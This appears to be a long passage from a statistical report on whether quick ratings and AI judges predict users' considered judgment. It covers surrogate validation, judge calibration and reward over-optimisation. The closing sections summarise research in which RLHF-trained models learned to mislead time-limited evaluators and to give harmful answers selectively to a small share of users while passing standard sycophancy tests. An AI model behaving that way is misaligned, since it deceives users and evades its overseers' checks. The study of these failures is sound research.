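An R² of 0.9 means a correlation of 0.95, well above IQWiG's threshold, but the team would still have to test more than half of its changes. Most changes have small effects, and even with a good surrogate the team can't distinguish a small benefit from a small harm. The shipping threshold also depends on how precisely the score is measured. At an R² of 0.6, doubling the score's standard error from one point to two raises the threshold from 2.94 to 5.18 points.

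The 10% limit applies to changes right at the threshold. Most shipped changes are well above it, and on average about 5% of them fail to help. Their average benefit is 0.38 points, compared with 0.05 for all changes.

These figures assume that the team knows the true averages, variances and covariance, but in practice it has to estimate them from its record of past changes. Schultzberg simulated this with a stricter 5% limit. With 100 past changes, an average of 3.3% of shipped changes failed to help, but one record in five produced a rule that exceeded the limit. With 400 past changes, about one in 17 did. The worst rule had a failure rate of 16.8%.

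### Mixing different kinds of change

Combining all of a team's past changes in one record can make their effects on the surrogate and the outcome look related when they aren't. A team will want to combine them because more changes give better estimates. Suppose half of a company's past changes were edits to the chatbot's tone, which on average lowered both the surrogate and the outcome by three points. The other half were upgrades to the underlying model, which on average raised both by three. Within each kind of change, the two effects are unrelated and each has a variance of 1.

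Pooling adds the gap between the two kinds to every figure. The covariance rises from 0 to 9, and each variance from 1 to 10:

pooled R² = 9² ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.81

The pooled record shows that upgrades did better than edits, which the company already knew. The company can't use it to choose between two edits. Schultzberg regards tests of AI evaluations across very different models as the extreme case of this problem. An evaluation can rank a weak model below a strong one and still be useless for judging a new prompt.

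In a more realistic simulation, R² was 0.72 for one kind of change, 0.02 for the other, and 0.27 when the two were pooled. The pooled rule shipped 9.8% of the second kind, and 10.6% of those shipped failed to help, more than twice the intended limit of 5%. A rule fitted to the second kind alone would have required a gain of 13.5 points and sent every change of that kind to a test.

The team should therefore define its classes of change before looking at the results. It can then check whether the slope differs between classes, and whether predictions hold for past changes left out of the fitting. In medicine, IQWiG similarly asks for evidence on how results vary before anyone assumes that a surrogate validated for one disease or type of treatment is valid for another.

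These checks can miss differences between groups of changes that nobody thought to compare. In one simulation, a fifth of the changes belonged to a hidden group with a weaker relationship. The estimated R² was 0.34, close to the true value of 0.33, but 26% of shipped changes failed to help, against a limit of 10%. Part of the safety margin in a risk limit should allow for hidden differences like this, and Schultzberg also recommends auditing a random share of shipped changes.

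### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on real data from Upworthy, the website whose headline experiments Persson and colleagues also used. Schultzberg started with 4,873 experiments, excluded those from a period when random assignment had failed and those with too few views, and kept one pair of headlines from each remaining experiment. This left 183 headline changes, sorted into ten classes by the first text feature that the new headline added or removed.

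GPT-4o mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it conveyed what the reader would get. The outcome was the click rate. Reliability was 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, so noise could hide only about a third of any relationship. The corrected R² was 0.023. It ranged up to 0.15 within single classes of change, but each class had only 9 to 27 changes, too few to distinguish any of these figures from zero.

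Because the relationship was so weak, the shipping threshold came out at 134 points, above the largest possible gain of 100. The rule therefore shipped nothing and sent all 183 changes to an A/B test, as a cautious rule should when its surrogate is uninformative.

The result is much weaker evidence about whether AI ratings can predict human responses. The model rated clarity, but Upworthy's readers often clicked because a headline left something out, so there was little reason to expect its ratings to track clicks closely. Persson and colleagues had more success when they asked the same model to predict clicks. The two studies measured different things, but together they suggest that what the model was asked mattered more than which model was used.

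### Using considered judgment as the outcome

Schultzberg's true endpoint is whatever an A/B test measures, such as engagement, revenue or resolved problems, and these may themselves be easy-to-collect proxies. A click shows that a headline attracted someone, but not whether they were glad to have read the article. Even the seven-day resolution metric would count a problem as resolved if the customer had given up.

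Validating a quick rating against such a metric doesn't show how well the rating predicts considered judgment. Suppose a rating predicts clicks with an R² of 0.6 across past changes, and clicks predict considered judgment with an R² of 0.6. The R² between the rating and considered judgment could then be anything from 0.04 to 1. It would be 0.36 if the errors in predicting clicks from the rating were uncorrelated with the errors in predicting considered judgment from clicks. To find out how well the rating predicts considered judgment, a developer has to measure considered judgment directly across a series of changes.

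Schultzberg's simulations suggest that a team needs at least 100 past changes, and preferably 200 or more, all from the class it wants to make decisions about, such as edits to the instructions for personal advice. Another class, such as new models or training on the rating, needs its own set of past changes. Few companies release 100 new models, so they will probably have to keep measuring considered judgment for each new model.

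The record has to include both changes that looked good and changes that looked bad. Many teams run a full experiment only after a change has passed some informal check, which removes much of the variation in the surrogate. Subtracting the usual amount of noise then overcorrects. In one of Schultzberg's examples, where the team had tested only changes with above-average scores, a true R² of 0.6 came out as 1. The team can correct for this only if it knows what the informal check was. Each experiment also needs its own control group, because a chance fluctuation in a shared one would affect several points on the graph at once.

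How precisely the team must measure considered judgment depends on how much the changes really differ. The table assumes that about 70% of users approve on reflection.

| Considered ratings per version | Standard error of the effect | Reliability if true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points | Reliability if it is 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.7 points | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 1,250 | 1.8 points | 0.54 | 0.23 |
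| 5,000 | 0.9 points | 0.83 | 0.54 |

With 1,250 replies per version, the trial of the personal-advice assistant would give a reliability of about 0.5 if changes typically move considered approval by a couple of points. The online metric in Schultzberg's example has a similar reliability, and the correction can still work at that level. If changes typically move approval by one point, most of the observed variation would be noise, and the team would need about four times as many replies for the same reliability.

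A record of 100 changes with 1,250 replies per version requires 250,000 considered ratings. A company with millions of users could collect that many next-day ratings fairly cheaply. Collecting four-week ratings instead, with a counsellor spending 20 minutes on each brief, would take about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work. Most teams that want a trial-level test will therefore have to use a cheaper form of considered judgment, such as next-day ratings, as the true endpoint. Next-day ratings would show how well a thumbs-up predicts what users think the next day, but not how well it predicts what they think after acting on the advice.

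## Correcting quick scores with a small sample of considered judgments

Few companies can collect considered ratings for every change they make to an AI model, but most could collect them for a small share of its answers. They could use that sample to convert quick ratings into predicted considered judgments, much as Persson and colleagues calibrated a language model's predictions of clicks. The predictions are right only if the relationship between the two kinds of rating still holds for the new version, so companies also need a way to detect when it has changed.

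### The surrogate index

Economists have a similar problem when they want to know how a training programme affects people's work many years later. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. They start with an experiment that recorded the treatment and the short-term measures but not the outcome. A separate data set contains the short-term measures and the outcome but not the treatment. The researchers use the separate data to learn how the short-term measures predict the outcome, apply that prediction to everyone in the experiment, and compare the averages of the two arms. The prediction is the surrogate index:

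index = expected true outcome, given the short-term measures and the person's characteristics before treatment

In the simplest case, each short-term measure has a fixed weight. Suppose a company has four-week ratings of its current assistant. It finds that a thumbs-up goes with a 30-point higher chance of later endorsement, and that asking the same question again within a day goes with a 40-point lower chance. In an experiment, a new version raises thumbs-up by 10 points and repeat questions by 5:

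effect on the index = (10 × 0.3) − (5 × 0.4) = 1 point

Judged by thumbs-up alone, the new version looks clearly better, but the extra repeat questions cancel most of the predicted gain.

Besides random assignment (or an adequate substitute), the method needs the same two assumptions as simulated participants, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy, Prentice's fourth criterion, is more plausible with several measures than with one, because an effect that isn't reflected in thumbs-up ratings may still show up in repeat questions. Comparability means that the same short-term measures must predict the same outcome in both data sets. It would fail if users had become more willing to press thumbs-up since the company collected its four-week ratings.

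Athey and colleagues point out that they can't test surrogacy with their two data sets, because neither contains both the treatment and the outcome. Smaller school classes, for example, might raise adult earnings through social skills that test scores don't measure, and collecting more test scores wouldn't reveal this. A paired study of a chatbot records both, so a team can test surrogacy for the versions it studied, but not for the next one.

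"The Surrogate Index" tested its method on a job-training programme that four places in California had evaluated by experiment. It left out Riverside's long-term results and the record of who had received training in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, then tried to reconstruct Riverside's results. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments produced an estimate close to the effect measured over nine years. For employment, the standard error was also 35% smaller, because the index leaves out later ups and downs that the early data don't predict.

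This is good evidence for that programme, but all four places ran the same one. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. For a chatbot, such a library would resemble the record of past changes that trial-level surrogacy requires.

### Causal Judge Evaluation, step by step

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, adapt the surrogate index to comparisons between AI systems. An AI judge supplies the cheap score, and a small number of expensive labels show what the score is worth. Their recommended procedure has five steps:

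1. Every system answers the same prompts, and the cheap judge scores every answer.
2. The team obtains expensive labels for a random sample of answers from one system.
3. It fits a curve that converts a judge's score into an expected label.
4. It averages the converted scores for each system.
5. It obtains some expensive labels for each new system and tests whether the curve's average error is still zero.

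The curve can't fall as the score rises. Suppose equal numbers of answers scored 60, 70 and 80, with average labels of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. The method treats the drop from 0.7 to 0.6 as noise and assigns both scores the average, 0.65. This keeps the average prediction for the labelled answers equal to their average label. Because AI judges often favour long answers whatever their quality, the team can also combine the score with the answer's length before fitting the curve.

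With few labels, the curve itself may be slightly wrong, so the final estimate includes a correction:

estimate = average prediction for all answers + average of (label − prediction) for the labelled answers

In the correction, the prediction for each answer comes from a curve fitted without that answer, because a curve looks too accurate on labels used to fit it. The confidence interval comes from resampling the prompts 2,000 times and refitting the curve each time.

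The last step is the main difference between this method and the original surrogate index. In the reversed thumbs-up example, a curve fitted to the old version would predict 68% endorsement for the new one instead of the actual 57.5%, an average error of −10.5 points. The team would detect this error about 85% of the time with 200 considered ratings of the new version, but only about a third of the time with 50.

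Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per system. If a system fails the test, the team should fit a new curve for it or report no figure for it. A pass is harder to interpret because a small sample can miss a large error. In the original thumbs-up example, 200 ratings give an 80% chance of detecting an average error of about 8.5 points, which is as large as the whole gain in endorsement. Detecting a two-point error with the same probability would take about 3,600 ratings. A team should therefore report the confidence interval for the average error as well as whether the system passed.

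An average error of zero is enough for comparing average endorsement, a weaker requirement than Prentice's. But the curve may still score advice about symptoms too high and recipes too low, by amounts that cancel out. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing subgroups separately, or dividing answers into ten bands by score and checking the error in each, though every extra test needs more labels.

### Results on 4,961 prompts

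The benchmark used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five systems. The base system was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The others were a second run of that model, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system designed to give poor, confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, was the cheap judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per answer, provided the expensive labels. Because GPT-5 labelled every answer, the researchers could hide most of its labels and see how well each method recovered the full result.

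They tried 25 combinations of sample size and label share, 50 times each.

| | Raw judge scores | Calibrated scores | Calibrated using length as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems in the right order | 90.9% | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| Typical error in a system's average, on a 0–1 scale | 0.083 | 0.022 | 0.026 |
| 95% confidence intervals that contain the true value | 0% | about 95% | about 95% |

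With the full set of prompts and labels for 5% of the base system's answers, the ranking was right 99% of the time. Scoring every answer and buying those labels cost about $4, compared with $55 for labelling every answer with GPT-5, which gives the paper's headline figure of a 14-fold saving. That figure excludes the labels for testing the other four systems. Testing takes 50 to 200 labels per system, so these could easily outnumber the roughly 250 used to fit the curve.

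The 99% is also less impressive than it sounds, because four of the ten possible pairs among the five systems include the deliberately bad one, which should be easy to rank. Averaged over all 25 combinations, raw scores already put 91% of pairs in the right order. Calibration alone raised that by about one point, and accounting for length added another 2.6 points, for a total of 94%.

The failure of the raw confidence intervals matters more when measuring how good a system is than when deciding which of two is better. Raw scores were typically off by eight points out of 100, and with thousands of answers the intervals were so narrow that they never contained the true value. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that uncorrected intervals never contained the true value when the judge's bias was substantial. Calibrating the scores but treating the calibration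 curve as exact produced intervals that contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. When 1,000 answers had only 50 labels, uncertainty about the curve made up roughly 90% of the total uncertainty.

Three of the four new systems passed the test for average error. The deliberately unhelpful one failed because the curve overestimated GPT-5's labels for its answers by 0.31 on average. According to Landesberg and Narayan, the ranking was still valid but that system's estimated quality was not. This shows that the test can detect a gross failure, but it is little evidence that the test can detect a milder one, such as a new version that flatters users slightly more. The researchers also had labels for 25% of the answers when they ran the test.

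The main limitation is that the expensive label was GPT-5's immediate rating of an answer. Nobody acted on the answers or reread them four weeks later. The benchmark therefore shows that a small model's scores can predict a larger model's. Both models came from the same company, so they may share preferences that people don't. Landesberg and Narayan assume that the expensive label reflects what the team values, and expect that in real use it will come from human raters or business results. Considered ratings from people would probably be noisier. Some users also wouldn't reply, so the replies wouldn't be a random sample even if the requests were.

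### How many considered ratings a quick score saves

If a team collects considered ratings on a random sample from every version, it can correct the quick score without assuming surrogacy or comparability. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) illustrates this with an invented student who tests a prompt for plainer writing. The AI judge gives long answers higher scores, and plain writing makes answers shorter, so the scores are disappointing. The student picks 15 answers at random from each condition and grades them without knowing which condition each came from. Prediction-powered inference uses those grades to estimate the judge's errors in each condition and correct the scores. It works even with a biased judge, as long as the sample is random and the human grades are good. Fifteen grades per condition can still leave a wide margin of error.

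How much the quick score helps depends on its correlation with considered judgment within a version. If quick scores are plentiful and r is that correlation:

considered ratings needed = (1 − r²) × number needed without the quick score

In the first thumbs-up example, the correlation r is about 0.4, so the trial of the personal-advice assistant would need about 1,050 considered ratings per version instead of 1,250, only 16% fewer. Halving the number would require a correlation of 0.71. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* shows that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the system it is judging, no correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

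Savings as large as 14-fold therefore depend on fitting one curve and using it for many systems. The method is most likely to go wrong when the curve is reused this way, because it may not suit a new system, and a team can only partly check whether it does. The alternative is a small saving that is almost always safe.

Choosing carefully which answers people rate can increase the small saving. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of answer whose ratings an AI judge predicts badly. For a chatbot, that might mean sampling advice about symptoms more heavily than recipes, then weighting the results so that each topic counts in proportion to its real use. If the judge can barely distinguish good answers from bad ones, the money may be better spent on having people check the system's answers directly. *From Self-Confidence to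 Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares this approach with calibrating the judge, and finds that the better choice depends on how well the judge makes that distinction and what each kind of check costs.

Convenience samples are risky with either approach. Landesberg and Narayan calibrated a judge on comparisons in which answer A won 30% of the time, then applied it to comparisons in which A won 51%. Its estimate was 14 points too low. An older correction, which estimates how often the judge wrongly passes or fails an answer, was off by no more than a point. But when the two samples matched, its confidence intervals were about nine times as wide as those from calibration, so it would suit a team that can't control which answers get labels. A company that calibrates only on ratings from users who reply to its emails may well be in that position.

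### When a judge treats two versions differently

An AI judge that is equally inaccurate about both versions shrinks the measured difference between them, as equally careless human raters do. Schultzberg works through an example in which the judge is slightly less accurate about one version. The judge normally passes 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. The new version raises the share of good answers by two points, but its style makes the judge pass only 87% of its good answers.

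| | Old version | New version, same accuracy | New version, judge misses more good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 63% | 65% | 65% |
| Good answers that the judge passes | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| Bad answers that the judge passes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| All answers that the judge passes | 58.55% | 60.25% | 58.30% |
| Apparent change | | +1.70 points | −0.25 points |

A difference of three points in the judge's accuracy turns a real gain of 2.0 points into an apparent loss of 0.25. Scoring more answers would only make the team more confident in the wrong result. If the team knew only that the judge's accuracy on good and bad answers differed by at most three points between versions, the true change could be anywhere from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2.

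With human labels from both versions, the team could find the problem and correct it. In this example, it would need about 3,500 human labels per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the two-point gain after correction, compared with about 9,000 using human labels alone. That reduction is worthwhile, but the team would still have to collect thousands of human labels, when it probably wanted a cheap automatic comparison.

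Schultzberg mentions a judge's preference for its own output as one cause of such differences. A company could easily create this problem by upgrading its assistant to the model it uses as a judge. Suppose the upgrade lowers the share of good answers from 65% to 63%, and the judge passes 15% of the new version's bad answers instead of 5%. The overall pass rate rises from 60.25% to 62.25%, even though the assistant gives fewer good answers.

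The research group Epoch AI has found a preference of this kind on real work. It gives models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one case, a model produced a cluttered chart where a human designer had made a clean one. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on six recent models in November. None met the employee standard, and models preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch's staff decided what counted as better, and they might favour their house style. Still, a company that wants to match that standard would be unwise to let the model choose between its draft and an employee's.

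When GPT-4o mini judged its own computer programs in an experiment by Landesberg and Narayan, its calibrated scores were 6.5 points too high on average (p = 0.006), measured by whether the programs passed their tests. A better model may not solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own output and sometimes increased it. Using a judge from a different developer seems sensible, but that judge could also prefer one version's style, so the team would still need labels for output from both versions.

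### Predicting a rating that predicts a judgment

Teams often use an AI judge to predict thumbs-up ratings because those are the only human data they have in quantity. If they care about considered judgment, they are relying on the judge's score to predict the quick rating and on the quick rating to predict what the user will think later. Both predictions can be accurate on past answers while the judge's score still fails to predict considered judgment.

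Suppose half of a chatbot's answers sound confident and half are correct, and the two qualities are unrelated. The judge passes only the confident answers. Users have a 30% chance of liking an answer that is neither confident nor correct. Confidence adds 20 percentage points to that chance, and correctness adds 30. Four weeks later, users endorse 80% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. In the company's records, users like 65% of the answers that the judge passes and 45% of the rest. They later endorse 65% of the answers they liked and 53% of those they didn't.

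Now a new version makes every answer confident without making any more of them correct.

| | Old version | Chain's prediction for the new version | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that the judge passes | 50% | | 100% |
| Quick approval | 55% | 65% | 65% |
| Considered approval | 60% | 61.2% | 60% |

The judge predicts the rise in quick approval perfectly, so a team that tested only that prediction would find nothing wrong. But the extra likes come entirely from tone, which doesn't affect what users think later. If the confident style also reduced the share of correct answers from 50% to 45%, quick approval would still rise by 8.5 points, while considered approval would fall by 2 points.

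The team therefore has to test each part separately. It can test whether the judge predicts quick ratings by comparing the judge's scores with thumbs-up ratings, but it needs considered ratings to test whether quick ratings still predict considered judgment. Both relationships can change with a new version, and an error in either one affects the final prediction.

*From Metrics to Meaning*, a study at Amazon by Zhao, Patterson and colleagues, is a real example of the first part of such a chain. It used a surrogate index to estimate how an update to a company chatbot affected user feedback. Fewer than 5% of the chatbot's responses receive any feedback, so the researchers had an AI system score responses on six qualities, such as whether they stuck to their sources and covered the whole question. They learned from the responses users had rated how those scores predicted a thumbs-up or thumbs-down,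 then predicted the feedback for unrated responses.

| Questions | Change estimated from actual ratings | Change estimated from the index |
|---|---|---|
| One theme that the update targeted | −0.362 | −0.029 |
| All themes | +0.164 | −0.059 |

All four estimates are statistically significant. For the targeted theme, both methods indicate that feedback got worse, though the index gives an effect less than a tenth the size of the other method's. Across all themes, one method indicates that the update helped and the other that it hurt. Zhao and colleagues attribute this difference to bias in who leaves feedback and consider the index more reliable.

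They may be right that the ratings are misleading. The estimate for all themes used only 134 rated questions, and the full monthly counts suggest no such improvement, since thumbs-up made up 17% of ratings in February and 15% in March. But the index was fitted to the same unrepresentative ratings, so covering more questions doesn't remove their bias. The index would also show smaller effects if the six scores predicted feedback only weakly. The surrogacy assumption requires that an update affect feedback only through those six qualities, which don't include tone, among other things.

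The researchers also did not assign the update at random. They compared February, which had 1,413 questions, with March, which had 6,616, so the users or their questions may have changed as well. They then used the index to predict that a further revision would improve feedback by 0.029, but did not report whether it did.

Even a perfect index of this kind would only predict thumbs-up ratings, which the study treats as the outcome. A company that wanted to predict considered judgment could ask a random sample of users for their considered judgments and fit the index to those. Judge scores and quick ratings could both serve as short-term measures, each weighted by how well it predicts those judgments. In the example of the confident chatbot, the judge's score and the thumbs-up would then have weights of opposite sign. At the same level of quick approval, a confident answer is less likely to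 be correct, because its tone accounts for some of the approval.

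## What changes when a model is trained on the ratings

In most of the examples so far, a team changed its chatbot and then used ratings to judge the result. When a team trains on the ratings, the ratings also determine how the chatbot changes, and a kind of answer that was too rare to show up in the validation study can become common.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers to one prompt. In chatbot terms, suppose a model gives a careful answer 49% of the time, a vague one 49% and a flattering one 2%. On reflection, users would endorse the careful answer 90% of the time, the vague one 60% and the flattering one 40%. The rating correctly ranks the careful answer above the vague one but ranks the flattering answer above both.

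This rating would do well in a validation study. If the team drew pairs of answers at random, the better answer would get the higher rating in 92% of the pairs that differed. Now suppose the team draws several answers to the prompt and keeps the one with the highest rating.

| Answers drawn | Winner is careful | Winner is flattering | Endorsed on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 2% | 74% |
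| 4 | 86% | 8% | 84% |
| 16 | 72% | 28% | 76% |
| 100 | 13% | 87% | 47% |

Selecting from four draws mostly gets rid of vague answers, but selecting from 100 mostly finds the flattering one and leaves users much worse off than no selection. The rating is the same in every row, so a team that had tested it only with four draws would have good evidence for using it and no warning about 100. Reinforcement learning can go wrong in the same way, because once an update has made the flattering answer more common, the next update starts from that changed model.

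### Picking the best of 16

As noted earlier, if a rating is true quality plus equally variable noise, the noise accounts for half of the winner's lead on average. To work out the size of that lead, suppose quality and noise are independent and both follow normal distributions with a variance of 1. The ratings then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so:

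gain in rating = 1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5

gain in quality = 2.5 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) ≈ 1.25

The second line uses a formula from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which divides the effect of selection between quality and noise in proportion to their variances. Quality improves 71% as much as it would if the team selected on true quality, and the gain keeps growing with the number of answers. The highest-rated of 1,000 answers would be about 2.3 better than average.

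This reassuring result depends on large errors being very rare. With normal noise, a rating of 5 is about 500 times more likely to come from a quality of 2.5 and an error of 2.5 than from average quality and an error of 5. If the errors instead follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with much fatter tails, then average quality and an error of 5 is about 2.5 times as likely as the even split. The higher the rating, the more likely it is that the answer is ordinary and the error is very large.

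Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can remove the whole gain. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) If rating errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the answers that qualify falls back to that of an unselected answer as a team demands higher and higher ratings. If the errors have very thin tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises indefinitely.

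*Whether or Where?* (2026) tested both cases by simulating a choice among up to 512 candidates. With normal errors, quality kept improving as the number of candidates grew. In all 24 settings with the heaviest-tailed errors, it improved and then declined. In other simulations, where the size of the errors varied from answer to answer, selection could fail even when the rating's ranking accuracy was 0.83. In the worst setting, the selected answer was worse than one picked at random.

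It isn't clear how often real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two and found mostly light-tailed scores, which suggests that the errors were light-tailed too. They doubt, however, that errors are independent of quality in practice. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that, under certain conditions, picking the best of several answers avoids the most severe form of the failure, to which reinforcement learning is more exposed. Losing the whole gain this way is therefore probably unusual. A reward with a ceiling, such as the predicted probability of a thumbs-up, also rules out unlimited errors, but it would not prevent the failure in the three-answer example, which depends only on how the rating ranks the answers.

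*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that picking the top-scoring answer can backfire as the number of candidates grows, even when scores are normally distributed rather than heavy-tailed, if wrong answers' scores vary more than right answers' scores. Suppose right answers score 1.5 points higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5. A right answer then outscores a wrong one 80% of the time, but by the paper's rough formula, the best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring right one at around 90 candidates. Quick ratings of advice could easily follow this pattern, because wrong advice ranges from obviously bad to very persuasive.

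### Choosing an answer for each prompt

A trained policy also has to choose an answer for each prompt, much as a doctor chooses a treatment for each patient. In statistics, an individual treatment rule assigns treatments based on patients' characteristics. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individual Treatment Regimes* that a surrogate can pass conventional tests and still produce a poor rule.

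One of their examples is the surrogate paradox again, produced by a common cause of the surrogate and the outcome. A more surprising example involves a treatment that helps everyone on both measures, so the paradox doesn't arise. Suppose a characteristic varies evenly from 0 to 1 across patients. As it increases, the treatment's effect on the surrogate rises from 2 to 3, while its effect on the outcome falls from 2 to 1. A doctor who can treat everyone should do so, whichever measure they use. But if there is only enough of the drug for half the patients, a doctor using the surrogate would treat the top half of the range, when treating the bottom half would improve the outcome more.

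| Who gets the drug | Average benefit per treated patient |
|---|---|
| The half with the largest effects on the surrogate | 1.25 |
| A random half | 1.5 |
| The half with the largest effects on the outcome | 1.75 |

Relying on the surrogate here is worse than treating patients at random, by 0.25 per treated patient. It is also 0.5 worse than the best possible rule, but 1.25 better than treating nobody. Xu and colleagues propose judging surrogates by comparisons like these. Other surrogates can do well on these measures. In a large advertising data set, rules based on whether people saw an advert or visited the advertiser's page produced many more purchases than random assignment would have.

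A chatbot gives one answer at a time, so choosing one rules out others that might also have helped. Suppose a reply about a loan has room for either encouragement or a warning. Encouragement raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 20 percentage points and the chance of later endorsement by 3. The warning raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 5 points and of later endorsement by 12. A paired study of either addition would find that both measures improved, which seems to support using thumbs-up in place of later endorsement. But a model trained on thumbs-up would learn to add the encouragement, and endorsement would be nine points lower than with the warning.

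A team that wants to train on ratings has to know whether the ratings correctly rank different answers to the same prompt. Evidence that ratings identify the better of two versions of a model on average isn't enough to show that they do.

### Optimising against a reward model

Gao and colleagues made the best-known early measurements of over-optimisation. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, then selected answers, or trained a model to produce answers, that scored well on the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores for the same answers rose and then fell.

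When they picked the best of many answers, the large model's score closely followed this formula:

true gain = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original model's. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The constant a sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and b sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the improvement. The gain peaks when d is a/(2b) and is gone when d reaches a/b. The researchers settled on the formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

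Gao and colleagues think the decline happened mainly because optimisation produced answers unlike those the reward models had learned from. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, but stop being better beyond a certain length. Independent normal noise would only slow the improvement, so it can't explain the decline. Larger reward models and more data both helped, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

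Collecting more comparisons improves the model only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and this curve accounted for 95–99% of the variation. On this curve, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The results don't always distinguish this curve from slightly different ones, but they clearly rule out a gain proportional to the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the distance a team lets its policy move from the starting model should grow only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data.

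Both experiments treat the large model's score as the truth, so they measure only the loss from imitating raters imperfectly. Gao and colleagues point out that the raters' verdicts may also differ from what people want, which is the main worry with quick ratings. But optimisation doesn't always make a given problem worse, as Sharma and colleagues found with Anthropic's reward model.

### Approval under a time limit

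In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people replace the large reward model. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The researchers trained two small open models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. For each task, evaluators judged the original and trained models on 250 questions without knowing which model they were judging.

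The researchers could compare the evaluators' quick ratings with something close to considered judgment. Three to five people without a time limit had established the right answers about the passages, while each program had to pass an average of 34 tests. For the passages, the researchers tried a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and a specialised one based on people's judgments of similar answers.

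| | Passages, general reward | Passages, specialised reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after training | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong, before → after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before → after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In all three cases correctness barely changed, so almost none of the extra approval reflected better answers. With the specialised reward, evaluators choosing between two options were wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier. Depending on the task and reward, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained than before.

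The reward for programming would have passed a test of agreement with evaluators. The researchers rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own. The correlation between this reward and evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The reward imitated quick ratings well, and optimising it raised those ratings.

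When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled evaluators much less often. That is good evidence that the rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. The size of the effect is harder to generalize because the models were small and are now old, and evaluators had three minutes, which is too short to read a passage of several thousand words properly. With more time, they might have caught many of the errors.

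### Feedback from a minority of users

Paid evaluators usually rate answers to other people's questions, whereas users rate answers to their own. This gives a model a chance to treat different raters differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style chats and travel booking (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). When all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, the models learned to give them within a few rounds of training.

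Realistically, not every user would do this, so the researchers reduced the share of users who did to 2% in the therapy-style chats. The model still learned to give those users harmful answers, based on what they had told it about themselves, and behaved normally with everyone else.

A change like this would barely affect an average. Even if all of those users switched from thumbs-down to thumbs-up, overall approval would rise by only two percentage points. A random sample of 140 conversations would include about three of theirs, and would have a 6% chance of including none. The trained model also scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so those tests didn't reveal the problem either.

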